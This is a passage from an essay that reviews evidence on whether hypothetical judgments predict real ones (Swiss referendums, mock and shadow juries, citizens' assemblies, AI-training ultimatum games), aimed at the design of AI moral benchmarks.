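Researchers could use the mouse experiment to test both worries. They would need to ask everyone, in both the real and hypothetical versions, whether pressing the button is right as well as whether they would press it. If the two groups agreed about what is right and differed only in what they did or said they would do, hypothetical items would be safe to use in a benchmark of moral judgments.

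### Votes on real applicants

Some benchmarks are meant to measure what rule people would choose for everyone. Choosing such a rule falls between making a judgment and acting personally. Its real counterpart is a vote, and voters usually work from a written description, as benchmark panels do.

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received an official leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) surveyed a sample of the same population about invented applicants, described with the same kinds of information. They compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected the survey answers and the real votes. In the survey design that matched best, where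 respondents compared two applicants side by side, the effects differed from those in the referendums by only about 2 percentage points on average.

Agreement is much better here than in the experiments with shocks and meals, and the leaflet may explain why. Swiss voters and survey respondents read nearly the same thing, so the real decision didn't add sights and sounds that the hypothetical one lacked. Voters also had little to gain personally from an applicant's success or failure. Value items about rules for strangers resemble this case more than the shock experiments.

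However, the comparison covers the effects of applicants' characteristics, not the overall share of applicants people would accept. Respondents could have been more generous than voters to every applicant and still have given each characteristic the same weight. The designs also varied in accuracy, so a benchmark that showed one case at a time couldn't count on the 2-point figure. Matching real votes doesn't make a survey's judgments fair, either. If voters penalised applicants for their country of origin, an accurate survey would reproduce that penalty, and so would a benchmark that used the survey as a reference.

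Voters may behave differently when they do have something to lose. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) set up votes in which the more ethical option was worse for the voters themselves, and varied the chance that a single vote would decide the result. People voted for the ethical option more often as this chance fell. Feddersen and colleagues attribute this to the satisfaction people get from voting ethically, since an ethical vote costs them less when it is unlikely to matter. Chen and Schonger's donors showed a similar pattern.

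A hypothetical item is the extreme case because the vote can't affect the outcome. If the result carries over to such items, a panel judging an invented case would look more principled than the same people voting on a binding rule that would leave them worse off. A larger vote on a real rule wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a voter among thousands may give up almost as little by choosing the ethical option as someone answering a questionnaire.

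This effect should appear only where morality and self-interest conflict. On most items about how an assistant should treat other people, panelists have no money at stake and only a remote personal interest. The item about telling a relative is an exception for parents of teenagers. Another exception would be an item about whether an assistant should refuse to help with a legal but selfish task that panelists want done.

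### Deciding alone

Nearly all these people decided alone. The students faced the cages one at a time, Dickinson's participants chose online, and Swiss voters cast secret ballots. Even the voting experiment depended on each person's private choice. None of this research shows what happens when people discuss a real or hypothetical case before they decide.

Majority voting can shrink or enlarge a difference in individual judgments, even without discussion. Suppose researchers drew voting panels of nine at random from students like those in the mouse study. If 34% of students would refuse to press the button, refusers would be the majority in about 16% of panels; if only 16% would refuse, they would be the majority in fewer than 1%. A benchmark that kept only a typical panel's majority answer would record "press" in both the hypothetical and real conditions. One that kept the share of students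 giving each answer would be off by about 18 points if it used hypothetical answers to predict real ones.

Discussion could widen the gap between hypothetical and real answers, or narrow it by supplying the missing detail. For example, if one panel member asks what it is like to be the person who suffers alone, others might see the case more as they would if they were in the room. This would have the same effect as the context that FeldmanHall and colleagues added to their scenarios.

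Discussion might widen the gap between hypothetical verdicts and real choices if people care more about looking good in front of others than in a private questionnaire. Bostyn and Roets (2017) found that people conformed to a majority that refused to cause harm, but not to one that favoured sacrificing a few for the many. If that also happens in conversation, panels that start with a majority of refusers would move further toward refusal, and the others would stay roughly where they were. In a case like that of the mice, this would push hypothetical verdicts further from what people did when they thought the shocks were real. But in the experiment with the orphanage meals, where people intervened less than they had said they would, it would bring the verdicts closer to the real choices.

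## Mock juries compared with real juries

Juries come closest to showing how a real outcome affects group deliberation, because jurors discuss a case together, have no personal stake in it, and reach a verdict that decides what happens to a stranger. Courts almost never let researchers listen to real jurors deliberate, so most jury research uses mock juries, whose verdicts have no effect.

Courts have been sceptical of mock-jury research. In Lockhart v. McCree (1986), the US Supreme Court considered experiments suggesting that juries convict more readily when courts exclude strong opponents of the death penalty. Justice Rehnquist discounted them partly because the participants were "not actual jurors sworn under oath to apply the law". In *Jurors of the Absurd?*, Bornstein and McCabe (2005) take this objection seriously and ask whether the lack of real consequences makes mock juries misleading.

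Mock juries also differ from real ones in that many consist of students who read a short summary of the case. These differences seem to matter little. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) reviewed 26 studies that compared students with other adults, and only five found a difference in their verdicts. Presenting a trial on video instead of on paper seldom changed the results either. Far fewer studies have directly tested whether it matters that mock verdicts have no consequences. Bornstein and McCabe found only five, the latest from 1986.

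### Why there are so few tests

Bornstein and McCabe describe three possible designs, and each has a serious fault:

- Researchers tell mock jurors that an invented case is real. Psychologists generally accept this amount of deception, but students who sign up for an experiment may not believe that they are deciding a real person's fate. A live trial in a courthouse might convince them, at great expense.
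- Researchers tell real jurors that their case is hypothetical. This would be easy to do and would answer the question, but it would be so unjust to the defendant that no judge would allow it.
- Some people decide a real case while others watch it and give a verdict that doesn't count. This needs no deception, but the observers have to sit through the whole trial, and they don't deal with the judge and lawyers as real jurors do. Researchers can compare the two verdicts but usually not the discussions, because real juries deliberate in secret.

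The last design would be easier to use with a panel advising a company than in a court, because the panel wouldn't need such secrecy. Of the five jury tests, one followed real trials and the other four deceived students.

### Three juries at the same trial

Zeisel and Diamond's *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978) covers 12 criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. An earlier report, by Diamond and Zeisel (1974), covered ten. Before an American trial, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors, and each side may then remove a certain number without giving a reason. To find out whether these removals change verdicts, Zeisel and Diamond asked the removed jurors to stay and form a second jury, and drew a third at random from people the judge hadn't questioned individually.

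All three juries sat in the courtroom throughout the trial, saw the same exhibits and deliberated in separate rooms. Members of the two extra juries knew that their verdict wouldn't affect the defendant. They cast a secret ballot before their discussion, while the researchers interviewed the real jurors afterwards to learn how they had first voted. In two trials the researchers couldn't find out, so they assumed that seven jurors had voted to acquit and five to convict.

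| | People | Individually questioned before the trial | Could decide the case | First voted "guilty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real jurors | 138 | Yes | Yes | 61% |
| Removed jurors | 85 | Yes | No | 66% |
| Randomly drawn jurors | 109 | No | No | 80% |

The randomly drawn jurors would have convicted in all 11 trials they heard. The real juries convicted in five, acquitted in five and couldn't agree in one. Bornstein and McCabe, who describe the 1974 report, see this as a sign that people demand more proof when a defendant's freedom depends on their verdict.

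The first votes of the removed jurors cast doubt on the idea that the randomly drawn jurors leaned toward conviction because they had no power over the verdict. The removed jurors had no power either, but they voted much like the real jurors. Defence lawyers had removed 54 of them and prosecutors only 31, and the defence was somewhat better at spotting hostile jurors, so this group should have leaned toward conviction even apart from its lack of power. The randomly drawn jurors also missed the individual questioning, which Zeisel and Diamond think may impress on people how serious their task is.

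The 5-point gap between the real and removed jurors has a margin of error of about 13 points, so power over the verdict could still have a moderate effect. But if the questioning explains most of the larger gap, asking panelists beforehand whether they can judge a case fairly might affect them more than promising them influence would.

It isn't obvious which juries judged better. The presiding judges told the researchers that they would have convicted in nine of the 11 trials. The randomly drawn juries therefore agreed with the judge nine times, and the real juries six times. In *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, his reply to Bornstein and McCabe, MacCoun (2005) warns against assuming that the judge's view is better. Researchers rarely have independent evidence of what happened in a case, so jury verdicts, like value items, have no answer key.

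The extra juries took the work seriously even though their verdicts had no consequences. They deliberated for 2 hours 12 minutes on average, compared with 2 hours 38 minutes for the real juries, and the recordings contain many heated arguments. The extra juries averaged about eight members instead of 11 or 12, which may explain their shorter discussions.

Deliberation, like majority voting, can turn small differences in people's first votes into large differences in verdicts. Zeisel and Diamond used an earlier study of 225 trials to estimate how often a jury convicts after a given first ballot. The jury convicts about 42% of the time if six of 12 jurors first vote "guilty", and about 84% if eight do. But the chance of conviction rises only from 94% to 100% between ten guilty votes and 12. If real consequences changed two of the 12 first votes, they could therefore reverse the verdict on a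 divisive item but hardly affect one on which most people agree. The effect would look erratic in a benchmark that recorded only final verdicts, so researchers should also record private votes before discussion.

### Students who thought the case was real

The other four tests used offences that a university might plausibly ask its students to judge. *Guilty or Not Guilty?* (Wilson and Donnerstein, 1977) describes three experiments about a student who had allegedly stolen an exam and passed on the questions. Some participants believed their judgment would determine what happened to him, and others believed the study was about how juries decide. In all three, participants who thought the case was real gave more guilty verdicts. In the third, they also remembered more of the evidence about the situation, which suggests they had paid closer attention.

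In a 1986 experiment by Kaplan and Krupa, students judged a fellow student accused of cheating on an exam they had all taken. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence, the severity of the penalty and whether the participants or an authority would choose it. Students who thought the case was real convicted more often than those judging a hypothetical case only when the evidence was weak and they would choose the penalty themselves. Kaplan and Krupa suggest that these students needed less evidence to convict because they were directly involved in the case. Honest students may lose out when someone cheats on the same exam, so the participants had a greater personal stake than jurors do.

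The promise in Suggs and Berman (1979) is the closest to one an AI developer might make. They told one group of students that their department chair wanted advice on a plagiarism case and would consider their opinions carefully, though those opinions might not decide the matter. They told another group that the case was hypothetical. The average penalty was the same in both groups, but, as Fitzgerald warned, equal averages can hide different reactions to a detail. Students who thought their advice might count chose milder penalties when they read testimony in the plagiarist's favour, while this testimony made no reliable difference to the others.

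In Wilson and Donnerstein's first experiment, by contrast, a description of the accused student's character affected guilt judgments only among participants who thought the case was hypothetical. Together, the two results suggest that people who expect consequences pay more attention to relevant facts and less to irrelevant impressions. This fits a theory of persuasion that MacCoun describes, in which people rely on superficial cues when they have little motivation to think.

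Finding an effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, as Evans and Brandt pointed out about the mouse study. MacCoun also notes that people find judging a mock trial engaging in itself, and cites research in which even people who dislike hard thinking responded to the quality of the arguments. If so, hypothetical jurors may already be motivated enough.

Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick (1979) took the most trouble to make their case seem real. Participants read the transcript of a hearing about a student at a nearby campus who had allegedly damaged university property. The researchers told some of them that the university had moved the case to their campus because of publicity. A man in a coat and tie, introduced as co-chairman of a disciplinary committee, stressed how important the task was. A woman secretly working with the researchers asked to leave because she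 had read about the case in the other campus's newspaper. The researchers instead told the mock jurors that the case had already been tried.

Participants who thought the case was still open rated their decision as more important for the defendant. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in their individual or group verdicts, recommended sentences, deliberation time or how much doubt they thought should prevent a conviction. This may partly be because the experiment was small. If its juries had six members, the 108 people who thought the case was open formed 18 juries. Comparing two sets of 18 verdicts has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about group verdicts than about individual ones.

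### Why the results disagree

| | Did the group deliberate? | Evidence that participants believed the case was real |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Zeisel | Yes | They watched real trials |
| Wilson and Donnerstein | No | None reported |
| Kaplan and Krupa | No | The researchers excluded three people who had noticed the deception |
| Suggs and Berman | No | 30% had no doubt that it was real, 53% had some doubt, and 16% had strong doubt or were sure it wasn't |
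| Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick | Yes, for up to 45 minutes | Seven of 108 wrote remarks that showed suspicion or confusion |

Asking people directly about their doubts seems to reveal far more doubt than inviting general comments. Kaplan and Krupa asked for comments, concerns or feelings and identified only three sceptics. Suggs and Berman asked specific questions, and 64% of the students who had supposedly been advising the chair doubted that their opinions would have any impact.

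Disbelief in the consequences can make a real effect look small. Suppose that believing in them changes the answers of 15 people in every 100, and that sceptics answer as if the case were hypothetical. If only 36% believe, the researchers will see a change in about 5 people in every 100. Under the economists' theory, however, any chance of influence is enough to produce the effect, so people who merely doubt that their advice will count should still show it. The jury experiments can't settle this because they didn't vary the chance that participants' advice would count.

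The cases may also explain why consequences increased convictions in some studies and reduced them in another. A juror can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Let *C* be how bad she thinks it is to convict an innocent person and *A* how bad it is to acquit a guilty one. If she puts the probability of guilt at *P*, convicting risks a loss of (1 − *P*) × *C* and acquitting risks a loss of *P* × *A*. She should convict only if

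*P* > *C* / (*C* + *A*)

A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only when she is more than 90% sure of guilt. If both mistakes are three times as bad when the defendant is real, the threshold stays at 90%. If only the wrongful conviction becomes three times as bad, it rises to 96%, and if only the wrongful acquittal does, it falls to 75%. Bornstein and McCabe point out that jurors who mainly want to avoid convicting innocent people should demand more evidence as the penalty grows. MacCoun replies that letting a guilty person go is also worse in a real trial, and sees no reason to expect one harm to grow more than the other.

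Real consequences may still have raised the stakes of one mistake more than the other in particular cases. Students may resent a classmate who gets away with cheating, while jurors in a federal court may fear sending an innocent man to prison. Students who choose the penalty themselves can also limit the harm of a mistaken conviction, which would help explain Kaplan and Krupa's result. But this reasoning could explain any pattern of verdicts, so it doesn't predict the next result. An assistant deciding whether to tell a relative about a user's self-harm could expose her to an abusive parent by telling, or leave her without help by staying silent. Putting the rule into effect raises the stakes of both mistakes.

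Researchers have also tried to avoid the problem of belief by varying the size of an imagined penalty. Vidmar (1972) found that mock jurors acquitted most often when their only alternative to "not guilty" was first-degree murder. Freedman and colleagues (1994) objected that the law requires more evidence for graver charges. When they required the same evidence for every charge, severe penalties did not make mock jurors less likely to convict. Even a clear result would have been hard to apply to real juries, because the step from no consequence to some consequence may differ in kind from the step from a small one to a large one, as Bornstein and McCabe warn. The vote on ticket stubs in Tucson supports their caution, since people there behaved differently only when their votes had no chance of influencing the outcome.

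### Real cases without real power

Mock jurors usually have no real defendant and no power over the outcome. Shadow juries watch real trials, so they have a real defendant, but their verdicts don't count.

| | The verdict has no effect | The verdict decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Mock jury | Possible only as a deception |
| Real case | Shadow jury | Real jury |

Wilson and Donnerstein, Kaplan and Krupa, and Suggs and Berman varied both whether participants thought the accused was real and whether they thought their own view could affect what happened to him. Each found some difference. Kerr and colleagues told the mock jurors that their case had already been tried, so both groups had reason to think the accused was real, and only their power over the outcome differed. They found no difference. The removed jurors in Illinois differed from the real jurors only in lacking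 that power and in how lawyers had selected them, and they voted much like the real jurors.

This pattern suggests that judging a real person affects people more than having power over that person. It rests on five small studies that differ in many other ways, and the randomly drawn jurors in Illinois don't fit it unless the lack of questioning explains their votes. If the pattern holds, benchmark makers could gain something by taking items from real incidents, removing names and other identifying details, and telling panelists that the incidents were real. They could do this for thousands of items without asking any company to adopt a rule.

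Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, argues for using many more shadow juries, which watch real trials alongside the actual jury. Mock jurors know that nobody they see has suffered a crime or could go to prison, and that there is no fact of the matter for them to discover. Watching a real trial removes these problems without interfering with the real jury. Researchers can also record shadow juries' deliberations and have differently composed groups hear the same case, which they can't do with real juries. Ross cites examples including an Oxford study from the early 1970s, in which shadow juries watched 30 trials, and a Korean study from 2013.

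Ross describes a dispute between two groups of researchers that shows why the method matters. They disagree about whether jurors believe rape myths, which are common falsehoods about, for example, how a genuine victim would behave. A University College London project surveyed real jurors after trials and found that hardly any believed them. A review that the Scottish Government relied on drew on mock-jury research and found overwhelming evidence that jurors do. Of 28 studies in that review on the link between these beliefs and reluctance to convict, 25 suggested a significant link, but only two included any deliberation.

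In a more realistic Scottish experiment, participants watched an hour-long video of a trial and then discussed it. Some brought up rape myths, but others very often challenged them. Surveys of individual mock jurors may therefore exaggerate how much a prejudice affects a group's verdict, although a challenge doesn't guarantee that the verdict changes. The same concern applies to benchmarks that use hypothetical answers collected without discussion.

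Usually only one or two shadow juries can watch a given trial, so it is hard to tell whether a verdict reflects the case or the particular people. Volunteers may also differ from ordinary jurors, since 87% of the real jurors in one survey said they would have preferred not to serve. Zeisel and Diamond largely avoided this problem by recruiting from people the court had already summoned, almost 90% of whom agreed to take part, but a benchmark panel has no such pool to recruit from.

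### Questions of fact and questions of value

Jurors mainly decide what happened, whereas someone answering a value item is told what happened and judges what would be right. The evidence in a trial limits how far a juror's motives can move her verdict. In Kaplan and Krupa's experiment, consequences affected convictions only when the evidence was weak. A dilemma about privacy and self-harm may have no strong evidence on either side, so consequences could matter more there than in most trials. However, jurors also make a value judgment when they decide how much doubt should prevent a conviction, and the Illinois juries seem to have differed on this more than on the facts.

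How to punish a plagiarist is a clearer question of value, but Suggs and Berman's participants answered it alone. Only Kerr and colleagues had groups discuss what someone deserved when the decision might have a real effect, and they found no difference. Bornstein and McCabe see the 45-minute limit as a weakness, because with unlimited time the dissenters on a mock jury might give in while those on a real one held out. But a benchmark panel with half an hour per item won't have unlimited time either, so the limit makes the experiment a better model of such a panel.

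## Citizens' assemblies with and without influence on policy

A jury's verdict normally decides the case, but almost every citizens' assembly gives advice that a government can ignore. Organisers often tell members that their recommendations will influence real decisions. Members can't be sure of this, and their best evidence is how governments treated the advice of earlier assemblies.

### How many recommendations governments adopt

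Estimates of citizens' assemblies' influence on policy range from over 90% to none, largely because people count different things. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) reviewed the existing studies and found that researchers disagree about what counts as an impact. Some look for a change in national policy, and others for effects on a regional administration or for public attention.

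Governments' own counts of the recommendations they act on tend to be high. The Irish government reported that over 90% of the 159 recommendations from its assembly on biodiversity were "in progress" or "implemented" (National Parks and Wildlife Service, *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss*, 2024). The *2025 review* by Bürgerrat, a German group that campaigns for assemblies, reports that the Bavarian municipality of Kircheseeon will carry out almost all of its panel's 73 recommendations. But "in progress" can describe work that officials had already planned, and the Kircheseeon figure covers only planned action.

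*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) applies a much stricter test. For each of 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies, Pfeffer and his colleagues asked what the government would have done if the assembly had never met. They used more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys, including some with the officials who drafted the policies.

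| Who counted | Assembly | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Parks and Wildlife Service | Ireland, biodiversity | The government calls the recommendation "in progress" or "implemented" | Over 90% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | France, climate | The government implemented it, in full or in a modified form | 20% in full, 51% modified |
| Pfeffer | France, climate | The assembly made a difference to the decision | About one in three |
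| Pfeffer | Austria, Germany, Scotland, the UK and Berlin, climate | The same | None in three assemblies, very few in two |

The French figures come from Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (2025), a briefing for the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies (KNOCA), and from Pfeffer. They can both be right. If a government already plans to insulate public buildings, an assembly recommends the same thing, and the work goes ahead, the recommendation is a success by the first standard but has no impact by the second. Such cases are common. In Pfeffer's study, about four in ten of the recommendations without impact added little to existing or planned policy, and governments or parliaments ignored or rejected the rest.

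The stricter count is the relevant one for a member deciding whether to read the briefing papers, because *p* in the economists' voting model was the chance that the decision-maker follows the vote instead of doing what it would have done anyway. Pfeffer's results put *p* at about a third in France and close to zero in the other five assemblies. If all 149 French recommendations were in his sample, roughly 50 of the 488 recommendations, or one in ten, made a difference, and nearly all of those came from France.

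These estimates depend on judgments about events that never happened. The officials who gave some of the evidence may also have preferred to think a policy was their own idea. Pfeffer notes that a journal asked for major revisions to the paper that sets out the method. The sample covers only climate policy, where measures are expensive and opponents are well organised. Governments may follow advice more readily on other subjects.

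### Abortion in Ireland

Since 1983, the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution had given a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, and only a referendum could remove it. According to Pfeffer, politicians widely accepted that the law had to change but feared a backlash from voters. An assembly let them share the blame with ordinary people who had studied the question.

The members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87% of those who voted were against keeping the Eighth Amendment in full. A parliamentary committee then examined their recommendations, and in May 2018, 66% of referendum voters chose to remove the amendment. The assembly favoured change more strongly than the country did, but the two votes aren't quite comparable, since some of the 87% wanted to amend the clause instead of deleting it.

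The members' influence was large but indirect, as they helped bring about the national vote that decided the question. They had less influence on their other subjects. An article from the Green European Journal, reposted by the blog London Green Left (2021), describes their 13 climate recommendations as more ambitious than expected, but concludes that the government moved less quickly and decisively on these other issues. However, O'Grady (2020), writing in *Science*, credits the assembly with a government plan to quadruple the carbon tax by 2030.

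The same assembly, with the same organisers, thus had much more effect on one subject than on another. The most likely reason is that politicians wanted help with abortion, which members couldn't have known from the invitation letter.

### The French promise

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate grew out of the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. President Macron suspended the tax and a few months later announced a convention of 150 randomly selected people with a budget of 5.4 million euros, according to the American climate magazine Grist. He said its proposals would go to parliament or to a referendum "without filter". The members received legal help to write proposals in a form that parliament could adopt.

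They made 149 recommendations, and Macron agreed to push for 146 of them, according to O'Grady. The recommendations included making "ecocide" (severe damage to the environment) a crime and writing climate goals into the constitution. In 2021, parliament created an ecocide offence that was less serious than a crime in French law, and the constitutional change failed because the two chambers couldn't agree on its wording. The convention also wanted to ban domestic flights where the train took under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

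Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred recommendations that offered incentives over those that imposed regulation, and responded better to more detailed ones. They also found that some of the convention's ideas were new to the established political debate. Pfeffer found that when assemblies had an impact, they most often added to a policy already under way or sped it up. He found no case in which an assembly stopped a planned policy or fundamentally changed a government's position.

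The "without filter" promise seems to have produced some of this influence. Journalists and campaigners checked the handling of each proposal against it, so ministers had to explain why they were leaving things out. Before the convention, ministers had been attacked for trying to tax fuel.

### Two reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in, who became president of South Korea in 2017, had promised in his campaign to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. His government halted construction, appointed an independent committee to run a deliberative poll and said it would follow the result. Jang and colleagues tried to imitate the poll's respondents with language models.

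Of the 471 people who completed the poll, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. About 53% also wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power. The government resumed construction, contrary to the president's campaign promise.

| | Ireland, abortion | France, climate | South Korea, reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 150 | 471 |
| Question | What to do about one clause of the constitution | How to cut greenhouse gas emissions | Whether to finish two reactors |
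| What politicians promised | To respond to the recommendations | To pass proposals on "without filter" | To follow the result |
| Verdict | 87% against keeping the clause in full | 149 recommendations | 59.5% for finishing them |
| What followed | A referendum removed the clause | About one in three made a difference, often in a weaker form | Construction resumed |

The Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors came closest to the conditions under which economists expect truthful answers, because it had one question, two options and a public promise to act on the majority. The French convention was furthest from them because its members were designing a package, so support for one proposal could depend on what happened to another. The Korean poll is also the only one of the three cases in which a government gave up something it had asked voters to support. But cancelling the reactors after spending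 so much on them would have been costly, and Moon may have welcomed a respectable reason to drop his pledge.

Even there, one member's vote had only about a 4% chance of deciding the result, assuming each of the others was equally likely to vote either way.

### Whether influence changed the recommendations

Pfeffer's six assemblies offer a rough test of whether influence changes verdicts, because only the French one had a strong promise of influence. In all six, most recommendations were more ambitious than government policy. Overall, 67% were more ambitious, 27% were about equal, and one was less ambitious. Members without such a promise leaned in the same direction as members of the French assembly.

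The measure is too coarse to show much more. It has three levels, so a plan to retrofit every home by 2030 counts the same as a suggestion to promote local living. The French members might have gone much further than the others, or held back, without changing the score. The assemblies also had similar tasks, and as Pfeffer points out, people who have to propose "solutions" to climate change are unlikely to recommend doing less about it.

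The closest comparison is between France and the United Kingdom. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes two assemblies with similar formats and sizes, 150 members in France and 108 in Britain. Both divided their members into groups by theme and produced far more ambitious policies than politicians had. The British assembly answered to committees of parliament and lacked the government's support, while the French one had a commitment from the president.

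Even the French and German assemblies differed in more than the promise of influence. In France, according to *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, the government was willing to act from the start, the assembly's task included drafting laws, political leaders were visibly involved, public expectations were high, the press followed the assembly closely and there were several follow-up meetings. Pfeffer and Newig conclude in the paper that these conditions reinforced one another. In Germany, a civil-society group with no formal ties to government ran the assembly. The group hoped to influence coalition talks after an election, but the assembly finished too late. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, also emphasise strong political commitment after studying cases in Belgium, Sweden and Ireland.

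An assembly with influence usually has better support as well. The French members had lawyers, for example, so if their recommendations were more precise than the British ones, that wouldn't show that the promise of influence had made them work harder. A government that intends to use the advice also has reason to pay for more weekends. Politicians find it easiest to promise influence when they expect to like the answer, so the expected answer can affect whether they make the promise. Nobody randomly assigned the promise in any of these cases, so its effect on members can't be separated from the effect of everything that came with it.

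### Who accepts and who refuses

A promise of influence may change who attends an assembly before it changes how anyone deliberates. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed 34 people who had turned down an invitation to one of three Belgian mini-publics. Two, the G1000 and the G100, were citizens' initiatives with no formal link to government. The provincial authorities organised the third, the Climate Citizens Parliament, and sent the invitations by official letter.

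| Reason for refusing | How often it came up |
|---|---|
| Preferring to spend time on family or work | Often |
| Another event on the same day | Often |
| Expecting the mini-public to have no impact | Often |
| Feeling unqualified to discuss politics | Less often |
| Disliking public meetings | Less often |
| Rejecting politics altogether | Less often |

"Often" here means more than ten times, and many people gave several reasons. One businessman had looked up the G1000 and found no way for it to influence anyone, so he didn't see the point. A 28-year-old woman said of the official climate panel that "people like us can't make a big difference".

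None of those who complained about lack of impact wanted the mini-public to decide policy directly. They wanted its message to reach the wider public and feared that only the participants would hear the discussion. In an earlier American study, which Jacquet cites, people who weren't interested in a deliberative event chose their reasons from a list, and "will not lead to binding decision" was among the four most popular. People considering a hypothetical invitation may ask for more power than those who turn down a real one. If so, a visible way of reaching an audience might be enough to recruit people who would otherwise decline a real invitation.

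The acceptance rates don't support this idea, though they hardly refute it. The province's official panel and the two citizens' initiatives each recruited about 3% of the people they approached, but the official panel asked for three weekends, whereas the G1000 lasted a day. The panel's greater influence may have attracted people while the time it required put others off. Some of those who refused rejected politics altogether and saw both the citizens' initiatives and the official panel as politicians' tricks. A promise from a politician is unlikely to reassure them.

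Not everyone who accepts an invitation attends. *Mini-Publics, Lack of Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports that 70% of those selected turned up for the G1000, 63% for the assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia and 52% for a similar forum in the Netherlands. Organisers usually correct the resulting group for age, gender and region, but they can't easily correct for trust in government.

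A promise of influence can change an assembly's verdict without changing anyone's mind, because it changes who volunteers. Suppose that half the public doubts that an assembly will have any effect, and that 2% of the doubters and 6% of the others accept an invitation. Doubters will then make up a quarter of the volunteers. If a firm promise persuades 4% of the doubters to come, their share rises to 40%. The verdict would change if doubters also held different views, as they did in Middleborough, where people who thought a survey would be ignored were much less likely than everyone else to support the tax. Researchers who want to know how a promise affects deliberation would therefore have to recruit everyone first and make the promise to some of them afterwards.

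Payment might attract some of the people who stay away. None of the three Belgian mini-publics paid its members, although deliberative polls and some citizens' juries do. Payment wouldn't help with people who feel unqualified. *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics* (Ballangé, 2025), a study of the European Union's citizens' panels, argues that scaling up often widens inequalities of education, gender and social background, especially when the subject is complex or unfamiliar. This may apply to rules for AI assistants, which are unfamiliar to most people.

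There is less evidence on how responsible members feel once they have agreed to take part. IO+'s *Citizens' climate assembly* reports that the members of a Dutch climate assembly commissioned by the cabinet were to stay together for another year to follow what happened to their advice. They told politicians to act on what citizens tell them, not only to say that citizens deserve a hearing. They seem to have felt responsible for the result. This doesn't show that they had weighed the options more carefully, and they might have felt the same about an assembly that nobody had commissioned.

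### The price of influence

Interest groups are more likely to try to influence a citizens' assembly if it can change policy. Pfeffer cites the argument that assemblies are less exposed to lobbying than governments and parliaments because interest groups can't offer members votes or careers. He also finds that lobbying often weakens recommendations after the assembly has finished, when officials turn them into law. Interest groups therefore have little reason to approach members if they can lobby the ministry later. If an assembly's verdict were binding, they would have to influence the members. Courts limit contact between jurors and outsiders, but assembly members go home between weekend sessions, read the news and talk to their employers.

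The sponsor can also shape the result without approaching anyone. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing by a British research centre, points out that sponsors influence assemblies by choosing the questions, the format and the response. A narrow question makes adoption more likely, as experts told Pfeffer, while an open one leaves room for ideas that challenge existing policy. A sponsor can get a high adoption rate by asking only about changes it would accept. The members then have real influence, but over few questions, and their verdicts provide no evidence about the questions the sponsor left out.

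Members may limit themselves to proposals they expect the government to accept. Someone who thinks a ban is right, but has noticed that ministers prefer incentives, may vote for a subsidy because she expects to get it. This is sensible politics, but it makes her vote a poor record of what she values. The French convention did not recommend a carbon tax, although its members were looking for ways to cut emissions and economists often recommend one. Pfeffer connects the omission with the way the task was framed. A fuel tax had also just set off the protests that led to the convention. Members may have thought a carbon tax unfair, unlikely to pass, or too divisive for their own discussions, so the omission alone does not show that they judged it morally wrong.

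This caution seems to have limits. The French members still proposed ecocide laws and flight bans, and their recommendations were generally bolder than government policy. If they had cared mainly about getting their proposals adopted, they would probably have stayed closer to what ministers already wanted.

Breaking a promise of influence also does harm. Pfeffer cites experimental research in which people's trust in the political system rises when governments honour an assembly's recommendations and falls when they don't. By his count, the French convention had by far the most effect on policy of the six assemblies. It also caused by far the most public discontent, because people compared the result with the promise of "without filter" rather than with what other assemblies had achieved. The criticism helped push some proposals through, but it also persuaded much of the public that the convention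 had failed.

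## Choices and deliberations that shape an AI system

People who help to train an AI model may change how it treats everyone who uses it, much as a climate assembly may change a law. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, have run experiments on how people, deciding alone, choose when they believe that an AI will learn from their choices. Separately, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow and trained a model on the answers.

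### Giving up money to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to play 24 rounds as the responder, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a second session within a few weeks. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them on every round. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training.

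In the ultimatum game, people who thought they were training an AI refused offers of $1 to $3, which researchers usually consider unfair, more often than the control group did. The two groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 equally often.

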